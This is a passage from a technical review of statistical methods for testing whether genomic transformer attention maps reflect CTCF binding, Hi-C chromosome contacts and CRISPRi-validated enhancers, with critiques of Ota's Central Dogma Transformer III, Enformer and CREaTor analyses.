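For the five held-out genes, Ota found that the enrichments persisted under circular shifts, which addresses the concern about runs. The analysis of 28 genes used only random bins. The random sets had a mean enrichment of 1.00, which is a useful check on the counting. If Ota had counted a peak spanning three bins as a match whenever any of them had high attention, the random sets would have averaged about 2.7.

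Runs could make the true standard deviation larger than the 0.27 that Ota found with random bins, but not by enough to change the conclusion. In the worst case, either all of a gene's CTCF sites would be in high-attention bins or none would, so its enrichment would be 10 with a probability of 10% and otherwise 0. The standard deviation would then be 3 for one gene and 0.57 for the mean of 28 independent genes. The observed 7.67 would still be almost 12 standard deviations above 1, so it is safe to conclude that high-attention bins and CTCF sites coincide far more than expected by chance, even without running circular shifts for all 28 genes.

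### The background decides what the enrichment means

Even with chance ruled out, attention to open DNA in general might be enough to produce the overlap with CTCF sites. CTCF sites usually lie in open DNA, and the DNase results show that the model attends strongly to open DNA.

In a hypothetical window of 896 bins, 100 are open, and all four CTCF sites lie in open bins. The model in this example can't distinguish CTCF from anything else, and its 89 high-attention bins are a random selection from the 100 open ones.

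| Background | Expected share of CTCF sites | Average share found | Fold enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 896 bins | 10% | 89% | 8.9 |
| The 100 open bins | 89% | 89% | 1.0 |

The enrichment of 8.9 is higher than the mean for version III, although attention in this example does not depend on CTCF. Circular shifts would not reveal the problem, because a shifted profile mostly lands on closed DNA. Shifting tests whether attention lines up with CTCF sites, which it does here because both follow open DNA.

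With real data, changing the background can reverse the direction of a result. Gafurov, Vinař and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Analysis of Annotation Colocalization Accounting for Genomic Contexts*, re-examined the overlap between exons (the parts of genes that remain in the finished RNA) and stretches of DNA that some people lack. Measured against the whole reference genome, the two overlapped more often than expected. When the researchers accounted for gaps in the reference genome, where neither feature can appear, the two overlapped less often than expected. Accounting for GC content, the share of G and C bases in the DNA, strengthened this depletion. *Mind the gaps* also warns against ignoring such gaps, based on pairs of tracks with no true association.

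A matched background compares the high-attention bins with other bins that resemble them. *matchRanges* (Davis, Mu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a propensity score, which here would be the probability that a bin has high attention given its openness, GC content and distance from the gene's start. The software estimates this score for every bin and selects comparison bins with a similar distribution of scores. The analyst should then check that the two groups have similar openness, GC content and distance. Matching does not control for properties left out of the score. For example, if the strength of a DNase peak matters, matching only on whether a peak is present is not enough.

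Matching also requires enough suitable bins. *Exonic enhancers are a widespread class of dual-function regulatory elements* compared each set of regions with 10,000 random sets matched for length, chromosome and GC content. The paper advises caution about its fruit fly and *Arabidopsis* results because regulatory elements cover so much of those genomes that little space is left for random regions. A 115 kb window has the same problem. If 24 of 25 open bins have high attention, as in the table that would give the odds ratio of 201, only one open bin is left for comparison. The matched bins would then have to come from all the windows together.

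It may be simpler to start from the assay and measure how many of its sites have high attention. The published counts show that 85% of CTCF sites do in version III, but they don't give the share for equally open bins without CTCF. If that share were also 85%, the model would be responding to openness. If it were 30%, openness clearly wouldn't explain all of the attention to CTCF bins, though some of the difference could come from what Enformer had learned about CTCF before Ota's training.

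There is some evidence that openness alone doesn't explain the result. Ota sorted the bins of the five held-out genes into promoters, active enhancers, CTCF sites and other DNA, and found the highest attention weights at the CTCF sites. Promoters and active enhancers are also usually open, so they should have received about as much attention if openness alone determined it. Ota reports an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 2.4, meaning that two group averages differ by 2.4 standard deviations. If the weights in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a random CTCF bin would have a higher weight than a random bin from the comparison group about 96% of the time.

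How much this adds depends on which group Ota compared with CTCF. If it was other DNA, most of which is probably closed, openness could account for much of the difference. But a *d* of 2.4 against promoters and enhancers would be strong evidence for something specific to CTCF sites. The bins also need to be matched on DNase signal strength, because the CTCF bins may be more open than the others. Ota reports a *p*-value of 10⁻⁴⁵ for the differences between the four groups, but this doesn't settle the question, because the test again treats every bin as an independent observation.

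Position within the window could also explain the overlap. Every window is centred on the start of a silenced gene, and promoters, open DNA and many CTCF sites lie near gene starts. If the model tends to attend to the centre, some overlap will occur regardless of exactly where the CTCF sites are. Random bins and circular shifts don't control for this, because both treat all positions in the window as equivalent. A simple control would be to exchange profiles between genes, for example by counting how many of *CD55*'s CTCF sites fall in the 89 high-attention bins of *ICAM1*. The exchanged profiles keep the preference for the centre but lose the connection to the local DNA. With 27 genes, 26 other profiles provide the background for each gene's CTCF sites.

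### Measures without a cut-off

A top-10% list doesn't distinguish the bin in first place from the one in 89th, or the one in 90th from the last. Three other measures use the whole ranking. AUROC works for bins as it does for pairs of genes, with the bins that contain a site as the true cases. The area under the precision-recall curve, auPRC, reflects how many false positives rank above each site. One way to calculate it is to go down the ranking, note at each bin with a site what share of the bins so far contain sites, and average these shares. Rank correlation compares the order of the attention weights with the order of the assay's continuous signal, so it doesn't require peaks.

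The next table shows three invented rankings of a window with 896 bins and four CTCF sites.

| Ranks of the four sites | Fold enrichment, top 10% | AUROC | auPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 20, 60, 400 | 7.5 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| 5, 20, 60, 100 | 7.5 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 1, 20, 60, 400 | 7.5 | 0.87 | 0.29 |

All three rankings have the same fold enrichment as *CD55*. Moving the lowest site from 400th to 100th place raises AUROC but barely changes auPRC, while moving the top site from fifth to first mainly raises auPRC. AUROC is the better choice if the claim is that CTCF sites generally rank high, and auPRC is better if someone plans to follow up the top few bins in the laboratory.

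AUROC can be high even when most of the top bins contain no site, because the window has so many bins without sites. The auPRC values are lower, but even 0.09 is 20 times the chance level, which here is 4/896, or about 0.0045. A gene with nine sites has a chance level of 0.010. Because this level differs between genes, raw auPRC values are hard to compare across them, and a paper should report the chance level alongside each value.

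Rank correlation avoids the peak caller's threshold, but in most windows it depends heavily on the order of the many bins with only background signal. Its significance also depends on how similar neighbouring bins are. If the correlation between neighbouring bins is 0.9 in both tracks and falls geometrically with distance, 896 bins contain about as much information as 94 independent ones. A rank correlation of 0.1 between the tracks would then be about one standard error from zero, instead of the three it would be if all 896 bins were independent.

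Each of these measures still needs a suitable background. In the example with 100 open bins, attention would have a high AUROC for CTCF across the window but about 0.5 among the open bins. The measure is much more informative when calculated only among open bins, or within groups of bins with similar DNase signal.

### Software for overlap tests

Several programs can run these tests, and they differ mainly in what their random sets preserve. *The Genomic HyperBrowser* applies several null models to the same pair of tracks. In its example comparing the histone mark H3K27me3 with repeated DNA, a null model that treats neighbouring bases as independent gives lower *p*-values than the more realistic models, which do not clearly reject chance. MCDP2, by Gafurov and colleagues, calculates *p*-values without random draws. It moves along the genome base by base, with set probabilities of entering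 or leaving a region, and these probabilities can differ between contexts. Gafurov and colleagues used GC content and assembly gaps as contexts, but open and closed DNA would also work and would address the main doubt about the CTCF result.

| Null model | What it preserves | What it assumes | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | The totals of the table | All bins are equally likely and independent | bedtools |
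| Shuffled spacing | Lengths of features and the gaps between them | The order of the gaps doesn't matter | Genomic HyperBrowser |
| Circular shift | The whole pattern, apart from one break | All parts of the window are alike | regioneR, shiftR |
| Block bootstrap | The pattern within each block | Blocks from similar parts of the genome are interchangeable | bootRanges |
| Matched background | The distribution of chosen properties | No other property matters | matchRanges |
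| Markov chain with contexts | Average lengths and gaps within each context | Lengths and gaps vary in a simple, geometric way | MCDP2 |

For a claim about CTCF, a matched background is the most important of these, and it should be used with circular shifts or whole-window resampling to account for runs. *Coloc-stats* offers several overlap tools through one web interface, which makes it practical to run the same comparison under more than one null model. A paper should report all the results, including those from any null model under which the enrichment disappears.

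## Comparing attention with maps of chromosome contacts

Overlap with binding sites can show whether a model attends to the right positions, but not whether it links the right positions. Hi-C and related assays can test the links because, like attention, they give a value for each pair of positions. But contacts become rarer with distance along the chromosome, and attention usually falls with distance too. An attention map and a contact map will therefore correlate to some extent even if the model has learned nothing about how the chromosome folds.

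### Distance makes unrelated maps agree

Distance accounts for so much of a contact map that it can sometimes replace the map. The activity-by-contact score, an established way to rank candidate enhancers, combines an enhancer's activity with how often it contacts the gene in Hi-C data. Avsec and colleagues found that dividing H3K27ac signal by distance, without Hi-C data, ranked enhancers about as well or perhaps slightly better.

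The following invented example has eight positions, four of them 10 kb from a promoter and four 50 kb away. Contacts and attention both fall fivefold from 10 kb to 50 kb, but they are unrelated among positions at the same distance.

| Position | Distance | Contacts | Attention weight | Contacts, observed / expected | Attention, observed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 kb | 120 | 0.0120 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
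| B | 10 kb | 120 | 0.0080 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 10 kb | 80 | 0.0120 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| D | 10 kb | 80 | 0.0080 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| E | 50 kb | 24 | 0.0024 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| F | 50 kb | 24 | 0.0016 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| G | 50 kb | 16 | 0.0024 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| H | 50 kb | 16 | 0.0016 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The raw contacts and attention weights have a correlation of 0.88, and taking logarithms first raises it to 0.94. The correlation is exactly 0 between the last two columns, where each value is divided by the average at its distance (100 or 20 for contacts, 0.010 or 0.002 for attention).

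Dividing observed by expected values in this way is the most common correction for Hi-C. The expected value is normally calculated from all pairs the same distance apart on the chromosome. Attention needs its own expected values, averaged over many windows, because it may fall more or less steeply with distance than contacts do. The correction works poorly where contacts are scarce. If the expected count is 0.5, one read gives a ratio of 2 and no reads give 0, so distant pairs contribute mostly noise.

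Another option is to compare attention with contacts separately within narrow bands of distance. The bands have to be narrow because distance still varies inside them. If contacts are roughly inversely proportional to distance, a position 50,000 base pairs away makes about 20 times as many contacts as one 1 million base pairs away. A single band covering that range would leave most of the effect of distance uncorrected.

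The stratum-adjusted correlation coefficient (SCC), from a program called HiCRep, combines the bands into one number:

$$\mathrm{SCC}=\frac{\sum_k N_k\,s_k\,\rho_k}{\sum_k N_k\,s_k}$$

Here *ρ*ₖ is the correlation within band *k*, *N*ₖ is the number of pairs in the band, and *s*ₖ is the product of the two maps' standard deviations in the band, computed after converting the values to ranks. In the example above, the correlation within each band is 0, so the SCC is also 0. *Contact-Guided 3D Genome Structure Generation of E. coli via Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses the SCC to compare generated contact maps with measured ones, on the grounds that distance and coverage dominate an ordinary Pearson correlation over the whole matrix.

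Coverage also distorts Hi-C maps, because some stretches of DNA are easier to sequence than others and so appear to have more contacts with everything. Hi-C software usually removes this effect by balancing the matrix so that every bin has the same total. Attention sinks and the vertical bands in Ota's DNA self-attention maps are a similar pattern. Dividing each column by its average removes them, and what remains is closer to a measure of which pairs are specifically related.

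If the claim concerns only a list of high-attention positions, matched pairs are simpler. Each high-attention position is compared with another at the same distance from the promoter. In a window centred on the promoter, this can be the position on the opposite side, so a bin 30 kb upstream is compared with the bin 30 kb downstream. Any permutation test should likewise exchange values only between positions at similar distances, because shuffling the whole window will make the effect of distance look like an association between attention and contact.

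### Few contact bins in a model's window

The Central Dogma Transformer's window contains only about 23 Hi-C bins of 5 kb, each covering about 39 model bins. It makes sense to average the attention weights within each Hi-C bin and compare the attention and Hi-C maps at 5 kb.

This leaves little data per window. A promoter has contacts with 22 other bins, and with 22 points a correlation must reach about 0.42 to be significant at the 5% level, even if neighbouring bins are independent. A full map of 23 bins has 253 pairs, but only 22 are neighbours, 21 are two bins apart, and one spans the whole window. Calculating correlations within distance bands therefore requires pooling many windows.

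Contacts within one Hi-C bin are far more common than contacts between bins. A few high-attention positions close to the gene's start could therefore raise the average contact a great deal unless the analysis leaves out the promoter's own bin. Programs that process Hi-C data often ignore the diagonal of the matrix and the bin pairs next to it for the same reason.

Micro-C could narrow the gap in resolution. Using bins of 500 base pairs would divide the same window into about 229 bins, each covering four of the model's, but the reads would be spread over roughly 100 times as many pairs of bins.

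### Attention at domain boundaries

A test at the boundaries of TADs can avoid much of the distance problem by keeping the geometry fixed. Avsec and colleagues did this for Enformer, comparing their 1,500 sequences centred on a TAD boundary with the 1,500 that had no particular centre. They tested three regions of the map with a Mann–Whitney test:

| Region of the map | Attention compared with the other 1,500 sequences |
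|---|---|
| From any position to the boundary | Significantly higher |
| From one side of the boundary to the other | Significantly lower |
| Between positions on the same side | No significant difference |

This resembles the pattern in Hi-C data. The design controls well for distance because each cell of the map compares the two groups at the same pair of positions in the window. For example, a query 20 kb left of the centre and a key 30 kb right of it are 50 kb apart in both groups, so any general preference for nearby positions cancels out.

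The three results are not fully independent. The weights in each row sum to 1, so if the boundary receives more attention, other positions must receive less. This alone can't explain the pattern, since it would reduce attention within domains by the same proportion as attention across the boundary. But with 1,500 sequences in each group, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the *p*-values don't show how strongly a boundary separates its two sides.

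Enformer's position term suggests a possible explanation for the higher attention at boundaries. One part of the term depends only on distance, and the subtraction cancels it. Another part depends only on the key, so a position can attract attention from everywhere, regardless of the query or the distance. A position with a strong CTCF motif could attract attention in this way even if Enformer does not represent it as a boundary. Avsec and colleagues found that CTCF was one of the key motifs behind Enformer's predictions at boundaries, with both positive and negative effects. Enformer would be expected to recognise such sites because its training tracks include CTCF binding and open DNA.

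The lower attention across boundaries is more interesting, because none of the training tracks records contacts. Still, it can be explained without folding. Histone marks often form blocks that end near a TAD boundary, and Enformer learned to predict these marks. Positions in the same block may be more useful for predicting one another's marks than positions in the next block.

Most of the comparison sequences have nothing special at the centre, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. A more informative comparison would use 1,500 sequences centred on CTCF sites that bind equally strongly but lie inside a domain. If those sites attracted as much attention and reduced attention between their two sides just as much, the model would be responding to CTCF sites in general. The boundary and comparison sequences should also come from the same part of the data split. Avsec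 and colleagues took the comparison sequences from Enformer's validation set, whereas the model would already have been trained on any boundary sequences from the training set.

*CREaTor* uses an insulation score instead, which adds up the contacts between bins just upstream of a point and bins just downstream of it. A low score indicates a boundary. The score is calculated from pairs of bins at the same distances at every point along the chromosome, which again removes the general decline with distance. The settings differ between studies. *An integrated view of the structure and function*, a comparison of methods for mapping the folded human genome, uses 25 kb bins and a 100 kb window, while *CREaTor* uses a three-by-three block of 10 kb bins.

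The developers calculated the score at 12,584 boundaries in K562, once from Hi-C contacts and once from CREaTor's attention. The average score dips at these boundaries in both cases, but not at the boundaries specific to GM12878.

But the positions of the regulatory elements could also make CREaTor's maps resemble the Hi-C maps. CREaTor reads only candidate regulatory elements, so its attention map has no values for the DNA between them. To make the Hi-C data comparable, the developers assigned contacts to pairs of elements. They then divided both maps into 10 kb bins and added up the values for all the pairs in each square. If every pair had the same attention and the same number of contacts, a square joining a bin of four elements to a bin of three would contain 12 pairs and be 12 times as bright in both maps as a square with one pair. Some of the "similar checkerboard patterns" that the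 paper describes could therefore reflect how many elements each bin contains. The GM12878 control doesn't settle this, because each cell type has its own list of elements, but dividing each square's total by its number of pairs would.

Distance could also partly explain why CREaTor gave more attention to pairs of CTCF-bound elements at the two ends of a domain than to pairs from different domains, which are mostly further apart. It is less likely to explain why the end-to-end pairs also scored higher than pairs with one element at an end and one inside the domain, which are closer together. However, the paper's results section describes the end-to-end pairs as elements that flank the same domain, while the methods section describes them as "on the same TAD boundary". If some of these pairs sit side by side at one boundary, distance could explain the second result too.

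### Central Dogma Transformer III

For each gene, Ota took the 20 bins with the highest attention, averaged their K562 Hi-C contacts with the promoter, and divided that average by the average for 20 random bins. Three of the 28 genes (*B2M*, *TFRC* and *GFI1B*) had no Hi-C records. The mean ratio over the other 25 was 1.30. Sixteen had a ratio above 1, and the ratios ranged from 0.34 for *CD19* to 2.75 for *CD55*.

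A Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave *P* = 0.020, but a permutation test with 10,000 draws gave *P* = 0.088. Ota lists the permutation result as a limitation and calls it marginal, but describes the signed-rank test as a significant parametric test, although it is nonparametric. Given these two results, Ota was probably right to leave the Hi-C evidence out of the abstract, but the main text still includes the claim that Hi-C data "independently confirm" the model's choice of CTCF sites.

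The ratios for all 25 genes are published, so readers can check how much the result depends on the choice of test. The results below are recalculated from those ratios. Of these, Ota reports only the mean and the signed-rank *P* = 0.020, and both match the recalculated values.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean ratio | 1.30 |
| Geometric mean | About 1.16 |
| Signed-rank test on the ratio minus 1, one-sided | *P* about 0.02 |
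| Signed-rank test on the ratio minus 1, two-sided | *P* about 0.04 |
| Signed-rank test on log ratios, two-sided | *P* about 0.15 |
| Sign test (16 of 25), two-sided | *P* about 0.23 |

The results differ because ratios are not symmetric around 1. If one gene's high-attention bins have twice the contacts of random bins and another's have half, the two genes should cancel out, but the mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. On a log scale, the two are equally far from no effect, and their geometric mean is 1. Similarly, of Ota's most extreme genes, *CD55* lies 1.75 above 1 and *CD19* only 0.66 below it, but *CD19* is slightly further from 1 on a log scale. The log scale is the better choice for ratios. On that scale, the 95% confidence interval for the geometric mean of the 25 genes runs from about 0.94 to 1.43, which is compatible with either no effect or a moderate one.

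The ratios vary widely partly because of the resolution gap. Twenty random bins fall in about 14 different Hi-C bins on average, but high-attention bins tend to cluster, so the top 20 may fall in just two or three. Their average then depends on very few Hi-C values and can easily be double or half the random average by chance.

Distance from the promoter could also produce a ratio of this size. Ota does not describe matching the bins for distance, and the contact values, which run from 14 to 156, look like counts, not ratios of observed to expected contacts. If contacts are inversely proportional to distance, high-attention bins spread evenly over the 35 kb on either side of the promoter, instead of the full 55 kb, would have 1.35 times the contacts of random bins. If they were spread over 40 kb on either side, the ratio would be 1.24. Both figures leave out the promoter's own Hi-C bin. A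 mild concentration of high-attention bins near the middle of the window would therefore be enough to explain the mean ratio of 1.30.

In the first Central Dogma Transformer paper, Ota used observed-over-expected contacts. The most striking Hi-C result is a CTCF site in contact with both an enhancer and its target gene. But Ota identified this site using gradients, not attention, so the result can't support the interpretation of the attention map.

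In the third paper, Ota claims more specifically that the model attends to the CTCF sites that contact the promoter and not to those that do not. The evidence comes from individual genes. At *CD55*, for example, the one CTCF site outside the high-attention bins has no strong contact with the promoter.

The per-gene results don't support this as a general rule. Across the 24 genes that have both CTCF sites and Hi-C data, the rank correlation between CTCF enrichment and contact ratio is about −0.34 (again recalculated from the published values). With so few genes, this is not clearly different from zero, but if the claim were right, the correlation should be positive. *CD19* has the maximum CTCF enrichment of 10, but its high-attention bins have only a third as many contacts as random bins. The three genes with the lowest CTCF enrichment (*IL21R*, *CD83* and *FCGR2A*) all have contact ratios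 of about 2. *MSR1* has no CTCF sites in its window and still has a ratio of 1.37.

This correlation is only an indirect test, because the top 20 bins may not include the CTCF sites. The published data would allow a direct test. Thirteen of the genes with Hi-C data have at least one CTCF site outside the high-attention bins. Together, these genes have 18 CTCF sites outside those bins and 48 inside them. If the model selects sites in contact with the promoter, the 48 high-attention sites should have more contacts with it than the other 18, after a correction for distance. One of the 18 sites belongs to *CD55*, and the other 17 would show whether that gene is typical.

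### Comparisons with other contact data

DECA is a transformer that uses the open DNA in a mixed sample to estimate the proportions of its cell types. It groups the open regions of each chromosome into patches, and attention links the patches. In *DECA*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared the attention weights the model learned from blood cells with Hi-C contacts in K562 at a resolution of 20 kb. Locations with high attention overlapped those with strong contacts more than they did after the Hi-C positions were randomly changed. Patches with high or medium attention also had stronger contacts than patches with low attention.

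The comparison is between normal blood cells and a leukaemia line with rearranged chromosomes. Much of the genome folds similarly in both, so the mismatch probably weakens the agreement more than it creates false agreement. A bigger problem is that the overlap is between single locations rather than pairs of locations. A location counts as a match if it has high attention to some patch and strong contacts with some region, even if the patch and the region are in different places. Regions with many active genes could meet both conditions, and moving the Hi-C positions at random would not control for this. A better permutation would keep the locations fixed and shuffle the links between them, exchanging only links that span similar distances.

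Luo and colleagues acknowledge that DECA's attention captures interactions between adjacent patches less accurately than Hi-C does. Since most Hi-C contacts are between close neighbours, DECA misses the strongest part of the signal. But a map that doesn't favour neighbours is less likely to agree with Hi-C merely because both decline with distance. An observed-over-expected comparison would show whether any agreement remains at longer range.

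*Cross-modal contrastive learning decodes developmental regulatory features through chromatin potential analysis* presents Attune, a model with cross-attention between genes and open regions. The paper avoids the mismatch between cell types by comparing attention in human blood cells with promoter capture Hi-C from the same kind of cells. Promoter capture Hi-C concentrates the reads on contacts with promoters. The model ignores pairs more than 1.2 million base pairs apart, which restricts the range of distances but doesn't correct for distance within that range. If contacts fall in inverse proportion to distance, an element 12,000 base pairs from a promoter will still make 100 times as many contacts as one 1.2 million base pairs away.

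*CREaTor* comes closer to a proper correction for distance in its test against ChIA-PET contacts at RNA polymerase II, which covers about 6.1 million pairs of genes and elements in K562. For each gene, the developers divided the elements into four groups by distance (up to 5 kb, 5 to 50 kb, 50 kb to 1 million base pairs, and beyond) and calculated AUROC and auPRC within each group. CREaTor had the highest median for both measures in all four groups, and its advantage was greatest at long range.

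Within the third group, distance still varies twentyfold, so a score based on distance alone could do well there. The paper compares CREaTor with such a score, so CREaTor's attention probably contains some information beyond distance. That information may be more about the elements themselves than about their links to genes. An element with a strong polymerase signal is more likely to appear in a polymerase ChIA-PET experiment, whichever gene it touches, and CREaTor received that signal as input. Matching the elements on polymerase signal as well as distance would show how much the attention weights add.

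*A Chromatin-Structure-Guided Framework for Predictive and Interpretable Regulatory Genomics* has the control most closely matched for distance. Its model, CHROME, predicts the activity of a stretch of DNA from its own data and that of its neighbours, which are regions that touch it in Hi-C. Attention weights determine how much each neighbour contributes. To test these weights, the developers gave each locus on chromosome 9 a second set of neighbours, made up of random Hi-C contacts matched to the real ones in number and distance. If the weights did not depend on whether a neighbour was real, the real neighbours would receive half of the total weight on average. At most loci, they received more than half.

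Distance can't explain this result, which makes it better evidence than a raw correlation between two maps. But CHROME received the contacts as input and was trained on real neighbours, so it didn't have to infer which regions touch. The result shows that the model can distinguish real neighbours from matched random ones when given data for both. The real and random neighbours may differ in openness or protein binding, and the model could use those differences without learning about folding.

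A similar test of a model that reads only DNA could use loops as the positive cases. Loops are pairs of positions with more contacts than the pairs around them, so the definition already accounts for distance. *An integrated view of the structure and function* identifies them in Hi-C and Micro-C data with two programs, one of which, HiCCUPS, works at resolutions of 5 and 10 kb. Each looped pair of CTCF sites would need a comparison pair that is the same distance apart and has equally strong binding but no loop. CTCF loops usually form between motifs that point towards each other, so the comparison pairs should have this orientation too. Higher attention between the looped sites would then be hard to attribute to distance, binding strength or motif direction.

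## Testing attention against experiments that silence enhancers

Even a perfect match between attention and chromosome contacts wouldn't show whether an element affects the gene it touches. CRISPRi tests this more directly. Suppose a model gives high attention to a CTCF site that binds strongly and touches a promoter. This would match the ChIP-seq and Hi-C data, but by the CRISPRi test it would be an error if silencing the site left the gene's expression unchanged. For this reason, *An encyclopedia of human enhancer–gene regulatory interactions* (Gschwind, Mualim and colleagues, 2026) judged predictions only by CRISPR experiments and genetic variants, not by Hi-C or ChIA-PET contacts.

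CRISPRi also provides a more independent test of most models than the other assays do. Enformer, CREaTor and EpiGePT were not trained on CRISPRi data, and researchers have checked the attention of all three against it.

### The screens

Most tests use two K562 screens from 2019, one by Fulco and colleagues and one by Gasperini and colleagues. Together they silenced more than 10,000 candidate enhancers. The Fulco screen used FlowFISH, which measures one gene at a time. Fluorescent probes stain the gene's RNA, a machine sorts the cells by brightness, and sequencing identifies the guide RNAs in the dim cells. If the guides for an element are more common in the dim cells, the element probably raises the gene's expression. The Gasperini screen instead sequenced the RNA of single cells, so the researchers could test each element against many genes at once. But a single cell yields few RNA molecules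 per gene, so small changes are easy to miss.

The share of positive pairs depends heavily on how one filters the data. Avsec and colleagues had one positive for every four negatives in the Fulco data, and one for every ten in the Gasperini data. *Enhancer/gene relationships* applies different filters to the Fulco data and gets 109 positives and 3,754 negatives, or about one for every 34.

Gschwind and colleagues reanalysed both screens, along with a third by Schraivogel and colleagues and further FlowFISH data. They also assembled a separate set from later screens to test models on pairs not used in training.

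| Dataset | Pairs | Positive pairs | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulco, as filtered in *Enhancer/gene relationships* | 3,863 | 109 | 2.8% |
| Combined K562 set (Gschwind and colleagues) | 10,356 | 471 | 4.5% |
| Held-out set from five cell types (Gschwind and colleagues) | 4,378 | 190 | 4.3% |

A pair counts as negative in the combined set only if the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a 15% fall in expression (for the single-cell screens) or a 25% fall (for FlowFISH). Without this filter, a model loses points for identifying real enhancers that the screen was too weak to detect. Even with the filter, an enhancer responsible for 10% of a gene's expression can easily be labeled negative.

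Some positives are doubtful too, because they may be indirect effects. To estimate how common these are, Gschwind and colleagues tested each silenced element against 100 random genes on other chromosomes. From this they estimated the probability *p* that a positive pair at distance *d* reflects a direct effect, which amounts to

$$p(d)=1-\frac{b}{h(d)}$$

Here *h*(*d*) is the share of pairs at that distance with a significant effect, and *b* is the share on other chromosomes. Suppose *b* is 1%. If 5% of pairs 20 kb apart are significant, the probability is 0.8. If 1.25% of pairs 500 kb apart are significant, it is 0.2. Distant positives are therefore the least certain, although they are the ones people most want a model to find. In the held-out set, Gschwind and colleagues weighted each pair by this probability, which reduced the 190 positives to the equivalent of 157. *Mapping enhancer–gene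 regulatory interactions from single-cell data* describes the same kind of weighting.

Gene type also matters, because in the combined set only 1.5% of pairs were positive for genes that nearly all cells express, compared with 7.6% for other genes. A score could therefore do fairly well by telling the two kinds of gene apart, without identifying any enhancers. Ranking the candidates for each gene separately, as well as pooling all pairs, would be sensible, especially for attention, because the weights in each gene's row are shares of that gene's own total.

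Enhancers also influence one another. Gschwind and colleagues silenced every pair of seven *MYC* enhancers. In 19 of the 21 pairs, silencing both enhancers reduced expression by significantly less than the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect if each enhancer partly depends on the other. In another analysis of 20 experiments that silenced all the candidates near a gene, the separate effects added up to more than 100% at ten genes. Attention weights can't reproduce effects of that size, because they sum to 1. Testing whether attention ranks the elements correctly is therefore fairer than testing whether it predicts how much each one matters.

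The screens have limitations that filtering can't remove. They can miss an element that switches a gene on but isn't needed to keep it on. The experimenters also chose which elements and genes to test, so a good result may not carry over to the rest of the genome.

### Class balance, distance and baselines

For each gene, one runs the model on the DNA around the gene's start and scores every tested element, for example by the attention from the start site to the 2 kb around the element. One then ranks the element-gene pairs by score and calculates auPRC. These steps are simple, but it is hard to decide what counts as a good auPRC.

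An auPRC of 0.3 is a much better result on the Gasperini data, as Avsec and colleagues used them, than on the Fulco data. This comparison assumes, for simplicity, that 30% of the selected pairs are positive at every cutoff in the ranking.

| | One positive per ten negatives | One positive per four negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 as a multiple of chance | 3.3 | 1.5 |
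| auPRC of the same score at the other balance | 0.52 | 0.15 |

The last row follows from counting 100 selected pairs, 30 of them positive and 70 negative. Going from ten negatives per positive to four removes 60% of the negatives, which leaves 28 and raises precision to 30/58, or 0.52. Going from four to ten turns the 70 negatives into 175 and lowers precision to 30/205, or 0.15. An auPRC reported without the share of positives therefore can't be compared with results from another dataset.

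Distance can raise auPRC too, because most enhancers that pass a CRISPRi test lie near their genes. Suppose 100 tested pairs are less than 20 kb apart and 40 of them are positive, while 400 pairs are further apart and only 10 are positive. A score that ranks all the near pairs first, but orders each group at random, has an auPRC of about 0.36, against a chance level of 0.10. Within each group it does no better than chance, which is 0.40 for the near pairs and 0.025 for the far ones. Calculating auPRC separately within distance bands reveals this, provided the bands are narrow and each contains enough positives.

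Even so, the attention score needs to beat simple alternatives. Distance alone is the first of these, and it has been hard to beat. When Moore, Pratt and colleagues tested several published methods in 2020, the best was only modestly better than distance. Dividing an element's H3K27ac signal by its distance from the gene adds information about activity. The activity-by-contact (ABC) score replaces the distance with measured contacts:

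$$\mathrm{ABC}_{e,g}=\frac{A_e\,C_{e,g}}{\sum_{j}A_j\,C_{j,g}}$$

*A* is the activity of an element, estimated from DNase-seq or H3K27ac, and *C* is how often the element contacts the gene's promoter. The sum runs over all candidate elements near the gene. For an element with an activity of 30 and a contact value of 2, the product is 60. If the products for all candidates add up to 200, the element's ABC score is 60/200, or 0.30. Like an attention weight, the score is a share of a total, but researchers can calculate it from two or three assays without training a neural network.

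On the combined K562 set, Gschwind and colleagues report an auPRC of 0.56 for ABC with DNase-seq and Hi-C averaged over many tissues, and 0.61 with H3K27ac and K562's own Hi-C added. Chance is 0.045. They also trained ENCODE-rE2G, a logistic regression that combines ABC with features such as distance, promoter type and the activity of neighbouring enhancers. It reached 0.66, and an extended version with more assays reached 0.74. Because ENCODE-rE2G was trained on CRISPR data, though always from chromosomes other than the one being tested, its results show what is achievable, and untrained scores need not beat them.

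Their results also show when distance is a poor substitute for Hi-C. With the ABC cut-off set to recover 70% of the positives, 44% of the selected pairs were positive when an inverse function of distance replaced the contact data, compared with 48% for averaged Hi-C and 53% for K562 Hi-C. The K562 data helped particularly beyond 100 kb. This is compatible with Avsec and colleagues' finding that distance works about as well as Hi-C, because Enformer reaches only about 100 kb to either side of a gene. H3K27ac divided by distance is a rather weak baseline for a model like CREaTor, which has a reach of 2 million base pairs.

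### Enformer

Avsec and colleagues compared Enformer's attention with two other scores from the same model. Both scores measure how much the model's predicted CAGE signal at the gene's start depends on the enhancer's DNA. CAGE is an assay that counts RNA molecules by where they begin.

Gradient × input measures how sensitive the predicted CAGE signal is to each base. Avsec and colleagues summed the absolute values over the 2 kb around the enhancer. For *in silico* mutagenesis, they replaced those 2 kb with random sequence, ran the model again and recorded the size of the change in the prediction. This is the closest computational equivalent of the CRISPRi experiment, although replacing a sequence is not quite the same as silencing it.

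Enformer's scores ranked the validated pairs better than random scores did at almost all distances. They also did better than scores from Basenji2, an earlier convolutional model that can't use DNA more than 20 kb away. Avsec and colleagues describe Enformer's performance as comparable to the ABC score's and in some cases better. The error bars on their auPRC values understate the uncertainty. Each error bar covers the middle half of 100 results, each calculated from a random 80% of the same pairs. These results vary only about half as much as results from new datasets of the full size would, so the error bars are roughly a sixth as wide as a 95% confidence interval, and small differences between methods may well be due to chance.

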